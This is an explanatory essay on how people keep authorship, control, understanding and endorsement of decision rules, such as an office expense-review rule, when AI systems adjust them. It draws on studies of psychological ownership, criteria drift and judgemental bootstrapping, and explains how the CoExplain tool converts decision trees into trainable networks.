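# Keeping people in control of their decision rules when an AI system adjusts them

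## Decision rules and what it means to own one

A decision rule is an explicit procedure that turns facts about a case into a decision. Offices use decision rules to choose which expense claims to check, employers to shortlist applicants, and teachers to grade answers. A rule can be a set of conditions, a decision tree, a set of weights or a few lines of plain language. People now give many of these rules to AI systems, which apply them and can often improve them, because a system can compare a rule with thousands of past cases and the person who wrote it usually can't. But each improvement may leave that person with a rule they did not write, cannot predict or would not defend. Whether the rule is still theirs depends on what it means to own a rule, which can mean several different things.

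Consider an office manager who handles expense claims. She pays most of them unread and has one rule for the rest:

> Review a claim if it is 500 or more, or if the receipt is missing and it is 100 or more.

A system with access to the office's old claims proposes a replacement:

> Review a claim if it is 430 or more, or if the receipt is missing and it is 100 or more, or if it comes from a first-time supplier.

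### The parts of a rule, and three ways to adjust it

A criterion is one consideration that a rule takes into account. The manager's rule uses two criteria, the amount of the claim and the presence of a receipt. A threshold is the value at which a criterion changes the decision. The amount has two thresholds, 500 and 100, while the receipt needs none because it is either there or not. A rule's structure is which criteria it uses and in what order or combination. In the manager's sentence, the words "and" and "or" express most of the structure.

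The structure is easier to see in a decision tree, a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The first question is whether the claim is 500 or more. If it is, the decision is "review". If not, the next question is whether the receipt is missing. If it isn't, the decision is "pay". If it is, the last question is whether the claim is 100 or more, and the decision is "review" if so and "pay" if not. Two paths end in "review", and a claim is reviewed if it meets every condition (the "and") along either path (the "or"). *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explanations of AI decisions that users can rewrite, describes rules in the same way but uses "attribute" for criterion and "topology" for structure.

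An adjustment is any change that a system makes or proposes to a rule the user gave it. It can alter a number, the structure or the wording. The proposal to the manager alters both a number and the structure, by replacing 500 with 430 and adding a new criterion with its own "or". CoExplain, the system that Chen and colleagues built, has separate commands for changing numbers and structure. One command, which they regard as the conservative option, only moves thresholds, so that "5 or more" might become "5.5 or more". The other, which they regard as disruptive, can add questions to the tree, rearrange them and bring in attributes that the user never mentioned.

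That seems right as a description of how much of the rule changes, but it is a poorer guide to what happens to the claims. Lowering 500 to 430 affects only claims between those amounts that have a receipt, since claims without one already went to review from 100 upwards. The change hardly matters if the office sees few such claims, but it matters a great deal if half the staff claim a rail pass for 450 every month. The manager could also redraw her tree to put the receipt question first without changing any decision. The effect of adding "first-time supplier" depends almost entirely on where it goes. Added with its own "or", it sends a sandwich for 12 from a new café to review. Tied to an amount, as in "first-time supplier and 200 or more", the same criterion would not send the sandwich to review.

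Rewording a rule may change its decisions, even though it looks like the most harmless kind of change. Suppose the system rewrites "the receipt is missing" as "no valid receipt is attached". Whoever applies the rule, a clerk or a language model, now has to decide whether a blurred photograph or a card slip counts as valid, and claims can move from "pay" to "review" even though no number has changed.

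### Four meanings of owning a rule

A person who writes a decision rule by hand usually has authorship, control, understanding and endorsement of it all at once, which is perhaps why the single word "own" has covered all four. Authorship means having contributed the rule's content. Control means being able to see, refuse, change and reverse what the rule does. Understanding means being able to predict the rule's decisions. Endorsement means accepting the rule on reflection, knowing what it does and how it came about. Once a system starts to edit the rule, the person can have some of these without the others.

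Even without AI, a person can own a rule in some ways but not others. Suppose the manager inherited the rule from her predecessor and wrote none of it. She can predict which claims it will stop, she can edit it whenever she likes, and she has thought about it and considers it fair. She lacks only authorship. Many people work with rules like this, and it is hard to see what is wrong with her position.

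Her position is worse if she wrote the rule and still believes in it, but head office has locked the settings. She can read the rule and predict what it will do, but if it starts to delay the wrong claims, she can only write to head office. She has no control over the rule, except in the sense that she can see how it works.

It is harder to find a case where only understanding is missing, because endorsing a rule already requires some knowledge of what it does. A points system comes close. The manager picks a dozen criteria, gives each a weight, and chooses a total above which a claim goes to review. She knows where every weight came from. She has checked that the rule sends about the right number of claims to review, and mostly the right ones, and she accepts it on that basis. But she cannot tell whether a particular claim will go to review without adding up its points.

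As for endorsement, imagine that the manager wrote the limit of 100 for missing receipts in a bad mood after an audit. She knows exactly what it does and could delete it this afternoon. If someone who had lost a train ticket for 110 asked her to justify it, she wouldn't try. (Endorsement can also lapse more quietly, since people's criteria shift as they apply them to cases, which researchers call criteria drift.)

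Chen and colleagues use "understanding" in much the same sense, saying that users understand an AI system to the extent that they can correctly anticipate its decisions. Their interface also shows what control can look like in practice. Users can lock a threshold so that the system doesn't change it, adopt only the parts of a proposal they agree with, and read a log of every insertion, update and removal. Their own version stays on the screen beside the system's.

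The closest concept to endorsement comes from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, which treats behaviour as autonomous when the person experiences it as self-endorsed. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal goals that a language model wrote for people, distinguishes this from self-concordance, the degree to which a goal expresses the person's enduring interests and values. A rule could meet both standards and still fall short of endorsement, because neither requires the person to know how the rule came about. If the manager took her opinion of first-time suppliers from a persuasive explanation the system gave her, and has since forgotten this, the new criterion may seem entirely her own.

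### The feeling that a rule is "mine"

An outsider could check who wrote a rule, who can change it and who can predict it. Psychological ownership is a feeling, and a person can have it regardless of who made or controls the rule. *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, by Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, defines it as the state in which a person feels as though a thing, or a piece of it, is theirs. The thing need not be physical, and the paper's examples include ideas, words, and a nursery rhyme that small children believe is theirs because they heard it first. So a person can feel ownership of a decision rule, or of only part of one. The manager may feel that the clause about receipts is hers and that the figure of 430 is not.

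Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, trace the feeling of ownership to motives such as wanting to have an effect, an identity and a place to dwell. In their theory, people come to feel it in three ways: by controlling a thing, by knowing it intimately and by investing themselves in it. The manager has done all three with her rule. She decides when it applies, she has watched it work on hundreds of claims, and she once spent an evening wondering whether 500 was too harsh. But she did not choose the number 430, has not yet seen what it catches, and has put no effort into it.

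Control and knowledge are thus both facts about a rule and sources of the feeling of owning it. These roles differ slightly, because perceived control is enough to contribute to the feeling. *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), a study of apps that a language model builds to a person's order, describes perceived control as a source of that feeling. It also notes that people may claim authorship of AI-generated text without feeling that the text is their own. Conversely, some respondents to a small survey in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026) felt strong ownership of work they could not have produced without AI, such as pictures for a children's book. Wei and colleagues recruited through their own networks and reached mostly heavy users of AI, so their survey shows that such cases exist but gives little indication of how common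 they are.

Psychological ownership also differs from the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. A person can own a rule for years, in the psychological sense, while it runs unattended every night. The sense of agency attaches to doing something: the manager clicks "accept" and feels that she brought about the change. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes a low-level feeling of agency, the background sense of control that accompanies voluntary movement, from the judgement of agency, an explicit conclusion about who caused what, which draws on beliefs and context. (Psychologists also speak of body ownership, which *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* defines as the experience of one's body as belonging to oneself. It has nothing to do with owning a rule.)

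Neither the feeling nor the judgement reliably matches the facts. Moore gives the example of placebo buttons, such as those at many pedestrian crossings, which people press under the impression that they are doing something, although a timer controls the lights. A slider marked "strictness" in the claims software could mislead the manager in the same way if the system gave its setting little or no weight. She would move it, see the rule change, and credit herself with a change that would have happened anyway.

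A subtler problem may arise even when the button works. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the sense of agency into three levels: originating and committing to a decision, carrying out an action, and causing an outcome. When the manager clicks "accept", she performs the action, and claims of 450 do stop as a result. But the intention may not have originated with her. If the system asked her whether she preferred 430 or 450, she may never have considered leaving the threshold at 500. Kong argues that generative AI acts mostly at this early stage, by framing the options and narrowing the range that a person considers. The framework is a proposal. It predicts that AI suggestions lower the sense of having decided but leave the sense of causing the outcome intact, which Kong leaves for future experiments to test. Still, it describes a difference between originating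 a decision and accepting one that a record of clicks would not show.

### More accurate, and less hers

Suppose an audit of the old claims finds many errors between 430 and 500, and more among suppliers new to the office. By that standard the adjusted rule is more accurate, which gives the manager a reason to want it. But the accuracy figure doesn't measure what she may lose. Part of the rule is no longer her work, and she has less control if the change takes effect overnight or if she must accept or reject it as a whole. For some weeks she will still predict decisions using the old rule and expect a claim for 450 to go through. Even with the audit's findings, she may not accept, on reflection, that a colleague who finds a cheaper new supplier should face a review each time.

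How much each loss matters depends on what the manager has to do with the rule, and one thing she has to do is answer for it. When a colleague asks why a claim is stuck, "the system found that 430 works better" truthfully explains where the number came from, but it gives the colleague a reason only if the manager can say what "better" means and agrees with it. Answering for the rule therefore depends on endorsing it. Authorship seems to matter mainly because people who write a rule tend to have reasons for it already, but a manager can also have reasons for a rule she didn't write, as the one who inherited hers does.

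She also has to catch its mistakes, which takes both understanding and control. A wrong decision can surprise her only if she expected a different one. Without that expectation, she has little to go on in deciding when to press a "reject" button. Even a good explanation of the new threshold may help less than expected. Chen and colleagues warn that explanations that appear reasonable can reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much and overlook its errors. One respondent to Wei and colleagues, who understood little of the code that an AI had written, expected to be annoyed at having to repair it because "I don't even feel responsible for it".

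Felt ownership matters most when a person must act on the result. Chi and colleagues argue this about personal goals, which are valuable for the behaviour they produce. In their experiment, people acted less often on goals that the model had written, even though those goals were better formed. An expense rule depends only partly on felt ownership. The software will stop claims at 430 whether or not the manager cares about the number, but somebody then has to read the claims, and a reviewer who regards the threshold as somebody else's idea may approve them without much scrutiny.

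Feeling ownership of a rule can also cause problems, however. Pierce and colleagues speculate that a manager with strong feelings of ownership may be unwilling to share information or decision-making authority. They also cite earlier work that used psychological ownership to explain both why people promote change and why they resist it. A manager who is proud of her 500 might reject a change to 430 without looking at the audit, and she would feel fully in charge of a rule that keeps missing the errors.

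## What people know about their own rules, and how their criteria change in use

People seem to know some parts of their own rules much better than others, which matters when a system might change one of those parts. The office manager could probably explain why her rule mentions receipts, but she would find it harder to explain why the limit is 500 and not 450. She may have picked 500 only because it is a round number. What people know about their rules also changes as they use them.

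### Criteria come more easily than numbers

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 university students write decision rules by hand. Each student wrote three, for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They chose attributes from a list and could see a guideline rule as background and an indicator of their own rule's accuracy. The researchers asked them to write a rule they understood and agreed with while trying to make it more accurate. The students explained their choices aloud as they worked.

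The guideline rules were more accurate, but most of the students preferred to follow their own reasoning. One student based her house-price rule on what she thought buyers wanted, so a house with a small living area could still fetch a high price if it had enough bedrooms. She said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Another followed the guideline rule, but only because its logic matched hers. Chen and colleagues conclude that people want the freedom to use rules that reflect their reasoning, even if those rules are somewhat less accurate. That is plausible, but the instructions asked for rules the students agreed with, and the students weren't risking their own money on a house. If they had been, they might have been quicker to choose accuracy over their own reasoning.

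Thresholds gave the students more trouble. They often knew that a criterion mattered, and in which direction, but not what value to set. One had heard that a high-paying job doesn't require a degree but didn't know what age to use as a cutoff. Another wanted someone to tell her the normal resting blood pressure. Many tried values around a first guess and watched the accuracy indicator. They wanted help with the numbers but also wanted to keep the structure of their rules. Some suspected that the structure needed work too but couldn't say where.

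In a later stage, the students could revise their rules after seeing real cases with the correct answers. Most went through several rounds of moving thresholds and adding attributes, but many still struggled to reach a satisfactory accuracy. One abandoned her rules after four rounds to try a different set, and two others rebuilt theirs late, when small edits no longer helped. Chen and colleagues took this as a reason to have a system suggest improvements, and later tested this idea in a larger experiment.

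These were students in their twenties from ten different subjects, so some of their uncertainty about thresholds came from knowing little about cardiology. A cardiologist knows what a normal blood pressure is, but even she might hesitate over the exact value at which a prediction should switch from "healthy" to "ill", because that depends on the other criteria in the rule and on which mistakes are worse. Similarly, the manager knows far more about expense claims than the students knew about hearts, but her threshold of 500 may still be a guess.

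### Good criteria, unevenly applied

Half a century earlier, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) had described a related weakness in expert judgement. A clinician who is bored, tired or distracted will judge the same case differently on different days, and this variation can only make the judgements less accurate. Goldberg proposed replacing the clinician with a formula derived from the clinician's own judgements, a method now known as judgemental bootstrapping.

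A judge rates a large number of cases, each described by the same set of scores. A linear regression then finds the weights for those scores that best reproduce the judge's ratings. For a new case, the weighted sum of the scores estimates the rating the judge would have given, without the judge's day-to-day inconsistency. The method's main attraction is that nobody needs to know the correct answers to build the formula.

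The formula also loses something. If the judge has noticed that two symptoms matter only when they occur together, a weighted sum will miss it. Goldberg expressed the balance between gain and loss in an equation:

> formula's validity − judge's validity = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Validity here means the correlation between the predictions and the truth. Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the truth, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between the two sums' prediction errors, so it captures any skill the judge has that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. The first product is the gain from applying the judge's weights with perfect consistency, and the second is the loss of that extra skill.

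Goldberg tried this on the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Clinicians believed that this diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which should have made it a hard case for a weighted sum. With Goldberg's rounded averages, the gain is about 0.072 and the loss about 0.046. The typical judge had a validity of 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. This improvement on a poor performance was small but fairly consistent. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the formula beat its own judge in 26 of the 29 cases.

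Dawes concluded more broadly that people, and experts especially, are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. In one of his examples, a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of 193 patients' biopsies and also rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features they had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them.

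A formula modelled on people's judgements does not always predict better than they do. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average had a validity of 0.35, while its formula had a validity of 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had less to correct. Dawes also discusses an apparent exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and did slightly better than their formulas, with 74 per cent correct against 72. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72 per cent of the formulas beat their officers, so the result can depend on how the data are prepared. Weighted sums also work best when a higher value on one criterion always points the same way, whatever the values of the others.

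A further qualification matters more for ownership: the formula may not be the judge's own policy with the errors removed. Its success is poor evidence that it has captured the judge's particular weights, because formulas with equal or random weights also do well. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that formulas with random weights outperform real judges. His later paper describes predicting how faculty would rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. Equal weights on three measures gave a correlation of 0.48, against 0.19 for the admissions committee (although the committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students). The person does reliably contribute the choice of criteria and the direction in which each one counts.

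That fits the students fairly well, since they also had views about criteria and directions but were vague about numbers. It is less directly relevant to the manager's rule, which software already applies consistently to every claim. Her inconsistency would show up in the claims she decides by her own judgment after the rule has stopped them. And a formula can only be "better" where there is an outcome to predict. An audit can establish whether a claim contained an error, but not whether it was reasonable to make a colleague wait two weeks for 110.

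### How grading changes the criteria

Bootstrapping treats variation in a person's judgements as error, but some of it may be criteria drift, in which people's criteria change as they work out what they think. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching people use EvalGen, a tool for checking the output of language models.

In EvalGen, a language model first suggests criteria for good output, which the user can edit, delete or add to. A model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs with a thumbs up or down. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these grades, failing as many thumbs-down outputs and as few thumbs-up outputs as possible.

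The researchers' trial of EvalGen offers some support for Dawes's view that people choose criteria well. For a product-description task, they chose four criteria themselves and graded 16 outputs. The resulting four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions, while a fully automatic system used nine checks and caught 49 per cent. Each set wrongly failed 39 per cent of the good descriptions. However, the two systems also differed in how they selected checks, and on a second task they caught the same share of bad outputs, though EvalGen used fewer checks.

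For the user study, Shankar and colleagues recruited nine people who built products with language models. Each had up to 40 minutes to use EvalGen on a ready-made task. The task required a model to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. One of the model's instructions was not to extract hashtags.

Two participants had a criterion that the entities should be proper nouns. At first they gave a thumbs down to any output with even one entity that wasn't. After they saw more outputs and found that the number of proper nouns varied, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. The criterion's name stayed the same, but its standard had changed, so some of their earlier grades no longer reflected what they wanted.

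The ban on hashtags changed in a different way. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag whole and sometimes dropped the symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike". The participant had not considered before whether the second version was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Of two other participants, one wanted no mention of Nike and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the latter.

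Five of the nine participants reinterpreted existing criteria in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. Shankar and colleagues describe a circle in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out their criteria. Grading first helped but didn't break the circle, because people who did so went on refining their criteria afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues quote one participant who found rules while grading that weren't in the written instructions, and another who thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

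One participant twice graded an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A tool that learns from grades will treat these as sincere judgements. Goldberg assumed that his clinicians had a stable policy despite their inconsistent judgements, but this participant's policy was changing while the grades stayed consistent.

It is less clear whether drift is an improvement. The person who thought about "#Nike" for the first time seems to have learned something about what they wanted. The two who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have decided that the stricter standard was silly, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't meet it. Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is compatible with either explanation. The difference matters for endorsement, because a teacher who revises a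 marking scheme after finding an ambiguous question can justify the change to the students, while one who revises it because most of the class got the answer wrong may only have lowered the standard.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, and compare the process to a court, where new cases keep raising new questions. They could not test this because no participant had more than 40 minutes. They also did not ask participants to grade the same outputs again after a break, which would have helped separate drift in their criteria from the ordinary unreliability that Goldberg described. Drift should persist and usually comes with a reason, whereas a tired grader's mistakes should mostly disappear by the next morning.

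### Drift in later rubric tools

Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *MetricMate*, where they asked six people to write criteria for a hospital chatbot that collects information from patients. The participants, four of them professional engineers, had 20 minutes with 50 patient messages and the chatbot's replies. They started with criteria they expected to need and revised them as they read. They added a criterion when they found something in the replies that the existing ones didn't cover, and redefined a criterion when a reply made it look wrong.

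The six participants also disagreed with one another. One wanted the chatbot to skip sympathetic small talk and get to the point, while two others liked the small talk as a sign of empathy. They could often see that a reply was bad before they could say why. One objected to a reply that used the phrase "it sucks", but could only say that the replies should not be like that. This complicates the view that people are good at choosing criteria. They may judge a case clearly before they can state the criterion behind their judgement, and a written rule can only contain criteria that somebody has put into words.

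MetricMate, the tool that Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed in response, lets users sort examples into groups and suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. It also breaks each criterion into smaller checks and shows examples that pass and fail. Users can rewrite a check they dislike. If they like the wording but disagree with how the model applied it, they can correct the verdict on that example without changing the check. A single thumbs down would not distinguish these two complaints. The researchers had not yet run a formal user study of the tool, so its effect on people's criteria is unknown. Their interviews support the idea that criteria drift, but only weakly, because the researchers asked people to write criteria while reading examples, which more or less invites revision.

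Other tools show users the difficult cases. EvalAssist, an IBM program for refining the criteria that language models use as judges, can generate borderline examples, such as ones that fall between "toxic" and "not toxic". *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary engineer whose criterion flags a chatbot as toxic for repeating an angry customer's words in an attempt at empathy. After seeing the example, he rewrites the criterion. In a pilot with five people, many of those who worked without the generator struggled to invent test cases on the spot. This is a reason to supply cases, but the pilot was too small to show how the cases affected people's criteria.

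To produce these examples, EvalAssist first writes its own definition of "borderline", which the user doesn't see. This may be harmless when testing a criterion whose meaning is settled. But if criteria depend on the cases people look at, the hidden definition has some influence on where the user draws the line. Some of the five practitioners Santillán Cooper and colleagues interviewed beforehand had a related worry, that synthetic examples would repeat a model's own patterns and never reveal anything new.

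In *DARE*, a framework for decision-support tools, Chatzimparmpas and Dimara argue that revising criteria is a normal part of many decisions. They distinguish decisions under uncertainty, where the criteria are fixed and only the outcome is unknown, from ill-defined decisions, where people must work out the criteria as they go. They argue that most tools for weighing options serve only the first kind. Their argument is conceptual and adds no new evidence of drift, but the distinction is useful for the expense rule, which involves both kinds. How many errors a limit of 430 would catch is an uncertainty of the first kind, and the old claims can help to answer it. The second kind arises because the manager may not know whether a first-time supplier is a good reason to delay a payment until she sees who is owed the money.

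### The text of the rule and the person who wrote it

If people's criteria change as they use a rule, its first draft records what they wanted before trying it. A system that treats that draft as the final standard can follow the text very closely and still fail to do what they want now.

The manager's draft pays any claim under 100 without a receipt. One week in March she notices that a colleague has claimed 95 on three separate days, each time without a receipt. The rule would pay all three, and she pulls them out for review. The system sees three decisions that contradict the rule and could repair it in either of two ways. It could change one number:

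> Review a claim if it is 500 or more, or if the receipt is missing and it is 95 or more.

Or it could change the structure:

> Review a claim if it is 500 or more, or if the receipt is missing and the person's claims without receipts that week total 100 or more.

Both versions send the three claims to review. The first is much closer to her text, but the repetition bothered her, and a limit of 95 would miss someone who claimed 60 on four days. It would also stop a single claim for 97 from someone who lost a parking ticket, which she would have been happy to pay. The second version changes more of the rule but comes closer to what she now wants.

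A system should not always follow her behaviour. Suppose that on the last afternoon before a holiday she approves a dozen claims between 500 and 600 without reading them. A system that fits the rule to her decisions might raise the limit to 600, but in this case the written rule is a better guide than her decisions. Her decisions can also agree with a rule she no longer believes in. She might hold up the claim of the colleague who lost a train ticket for 110 because she wants to treat everyone alike, as the participant in the EvalGen study did with the grades. The system would then count her decision as support for the limit.

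Still harder is the case where the system helped to change her mind. Suppose that for a month it shows her claims between 430 and 500 that turned out to contain errors, and none of the many that were fine. By April she thinks that 500 is too lax and types 430 into the rule herself. The edit is hers, and she may mean it. But her new standard rests on a selection that she didn't make and perhaps didn't notice. (An explanation of why 430 is better could have a similar effect.)

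A system needs evidence about where a change came from as well as what it was. If a person typed and explained an edit before seeing any suggestion, the edit is good evidence of what she wants. Her overriding a decision is weaker evidence, because several rules could explain it. Accepting a proposal shows only that she was willing to accept it in the form she saw, and letting a claim through without comment may show nothing about what she wants.

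Often the system could simply ask. The two repairs of the March rule disagree about a lone claim for 97 without a receipt, so the system would learn more from one question about such a claim than it did from the three overrides. The question isn't quite neutral, since she may never have thought about weekly totals until she tries to answer it. But she can at least see that the system is asking, which she couldn't if it chose 95 without telling her.

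## How a system adjusts a rule

Once a system has some evidence of what the manager wants, it needs a procedure for turning that evidence into a different rule. Depending on the procedure, she may end up with her own sentence containing a new number, a chart she didn't draw, or her rule on the screen while a separate model decides some of the claims.

CoExplain converts the user's decision tree into a neural network, trains the network on past cases, and then draws a new tree that describes what the trained network does.

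### Turning a tree into a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. Networks are useful because a standard method, gradient descent, can improve all their weights and biases together. For each one, it calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the errors on past cases, and makes a small change in that direction. Gradient descent doesn't work on a tree because moving a threshold slightly, such as from 500 to 499, usually changes no decision, so there is no sign of whether the change helped.

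The conversion is easiest to follow on a shorter version of the manager's rule:

> Review a claim if it is 500 or more, or if the receipt is missing.

As a tree, this rule has two questions. The first is whether the claim is 500 or more. If it isn't, the second is whether the receipt is missing. A network works only with numbers, so a missing receipt counts as 1 and an attached one as 0, and the second question becomes whether this number is at least 0.5. Suppose a colleague claims 450 and attaches the receipt. Both answers are "no", so the claim is paid.

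In the first layer of the network, each question gets a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". With x₁ for the amount and x₂ for the receipt, the four neurons are:

> a₁₁ = step(x₁ − 500), for "500 or more"
>
> a₁₂ = step(500 − x₁), for "under 500"
>
> a₁₃ = step(x₂ − 0.5), for "receipt missing"
>
> a₁₄ = step(0.5 − x₂), for "receipt attached"

The step function gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. A claim for exactly 500 counts as "500 or more". The threshold of 500 has become two biases, −500 in one neuron and +500 in the paired neuron. For the claim of 450 with a receipt, the four values are 0, 1, 0 and 1.

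The second layer has one neuron for each path through the tree. The path for claims of 500 or more involves only one question, so its value passes through unchanged. The other two paths each need an "and", and CoExplain uses a formula from many-valued logic, the Łukasiewicz conjunction, which adds two values, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0:

> a₂₃ = max(0, a₁₂ + a₁₃ − 1), for "under 500 and receipt missing"
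>
> a₂₄ = max(0, a₁₂ + a₁₄ − 1), for "under 500 and receipt attached"

The result is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Here a₂₃ is 0 and a₂₄ is 1. The output layer then adds up the paths that lead to the same decision, with a cap of 1, which is the Łukasiewicz version of "or":

> review = min(1, a₁₁ + a₂₃)
>
> pay = min(1, a₂₄)

The network gives 0 for "review" and 1 for "pay", so it pays the claim, as the tree does. Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, which is true with step functions because each neuron encodes only a question or a path from the tree.

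### What the smooth version changes

A step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so gradient descent runs into the same problem as it did on the tree. CoExplain replaces the step in the first layer with a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the distance from the threshold. This S-shaped curve rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at the threshold. Gradient descent can now train the network, but the network's answers are no longer guaranteed to match the tree's.

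The difference depends on something as dull as the unit of measurement. These are the values for the same claim of 450 with a receipt:

| | Step function | Sigmoid, amount in single units | Sigmoid, amount in hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Under 500 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Receipt missing | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Receipt attached | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Under 500 and receipt missing | 0 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
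| Under 500 and receipt attached | 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| **Review** | 0 | 0.38 | **0.38** |
| **Pay** | **1** | **0.62** | 0.24 |

When the amount is measured in single units, 450 is far from 500, and the network still pays the claim. In hundreds, 4.5 is only half a unit from 5, so the network treats the claim as partly a large one. It also treats the receipt as partly missing. Both count against paying, so even before any training, the network sends to review a claim that the manager's rule would pay.

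This case is invented, and a designer could avoid the problem by making the curve steeper. But a steep curve is nearly flat a short distance from the threshold, so the network would learn almost nothing from a claim for 450. A gentler curve lets the network learn from more of the old claims but blurs the rule more.

### Training the thresholds or training everything

The system needs past cases with the correct answers to train on, such as old claims that have been audited. CoExplain's conservative command freezes every weight and bias except the biases in the first layer, where the thresholds are. Training then lowers the limit of 500 a little for each claim of about 450 that turned out to contain an error, and raises it again for each one that was fine. The limit settles roughly where these changes balance. The manager's two criteria and her "or" do not change.

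For a rule this small, the network is hardly necessary, since a computer could try every amount between 1 and 1,000 and keep the best. The network is more useful when the structure may change too. CoExplain's disruptive command unfreezes all the weights and biases, including those of some spare neurons that the system adds during the conversion. The spare neurons start with weights of zero, so they have no effect at first. Training can give one of them a weight on, say, whether the supplier is new, and the network then has a criterion that the manager never mentioned. (Penalties, locks and sliders let the user limit how far this goes.)

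Structural training can also blend criteria. A neuron that began by testing only the amount might end up testing whether the amount, plus 20 for every day the claim is late, reaches 480. The new test could well predict errors better, but nobody could tell a colleague a single limit for the amount, because the limit would depend on how late the claim is.

### Drawing a tree the user can read

To show the user what the trained network does, CoExplain uses distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. It runs the past cases through the network and fits a new decision tree to the network's decisions instead of to the correct answers. If the network wrongly pays a certain kind of claim, a good distilled tree will pay it too. The fitting method, CART, picks the question that best separates the cases, then the best question for each resulting group, and so on, without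 revisiting earlier choices.

Converting the trained network back into a tree loses some detail. A tree with one criterion per question can only approximate the blended test of amount and lateness, using a series of separate questions about each. Even threshold training can produce a result that a tree cannot express. The manager's limit is stored in two neurons, and if training shifts their biases by different amounts, no single number describes the result.

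In Chen and colleagues' main user study, the tree agreed with the network 97.5 per cent of the time for incomes, 96.8 per cent for house prices and 96.5 per cent for heart disease. At 97 per cent agreement, an office with 1,000 claims a month would still have 30 that the chart gets wrong, and the manager could not tell which. She might edit a branch to fix a decision that did not come from that branch. The researchers found almost no sign that lower agreement made people's edits less effective, but agreement was high throughout, so a worse-fitting chart might still mislead people.

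The trees in that study had at most four levels of questions and 16 end points, which corresponds to a network of about 150 neurons. An unpruned tree ten levels deep could correspond to 20,460 neurons. The software could handle that, but few people would read the chart. For rules as small as the manager's, the office could simply discard the network and let the distilled tree decide the claims. It might lose a little accuracy, but the manager would be reading the rule actually in use.

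### Correcting cases instead of rules

A person can also adjust a system without editing its rules, by marking individual decisions as right or wrong and letting the system retrain. Chen and colleagues compared this with rule editing in a simulation on the heart-disease task, which had 460 cases. They generated the labels with a decision tree that represented the knowledge the system was meant to learn, so every label was correct. The retrained network needed 148 labels, about a third of the cases, to match the average result of CoExplain's users. At 6.6 seconds a label, a person would take 16 minutes to label that many cases, whereas the users spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing.

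The comparison favours rule editing more than it appears to, because the researchers had given the users that same tree as background beforehand. The users could copy much of the answer, while the retrained network had to work it out from cases. The simulation is good evidence that editing is quicker for someone who can already state the rule. It is less relevant to people like those who disliked a chatbot's reply before they could say why, because they could have labelled the reply straight away but had no rule to edit.

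Labels also leave the user with less to inspect. After 148 corrections, the system decides differently, but she has no statement of what changed unless someone distils one for her. However, retraining kept improving as the number of labels grew, and Chen and colleagues accept that with enough labels it could overtake rule editing.

### Leaving the trained model alone

Rule editing in CoExplain and relabelling both change the model that makes the decisions. An older approach leaves the model unchanged and applies the user's edits on top of it. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) proposed such an overlay in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, for organisations whose policies change faster than they can collect new data and retrain.

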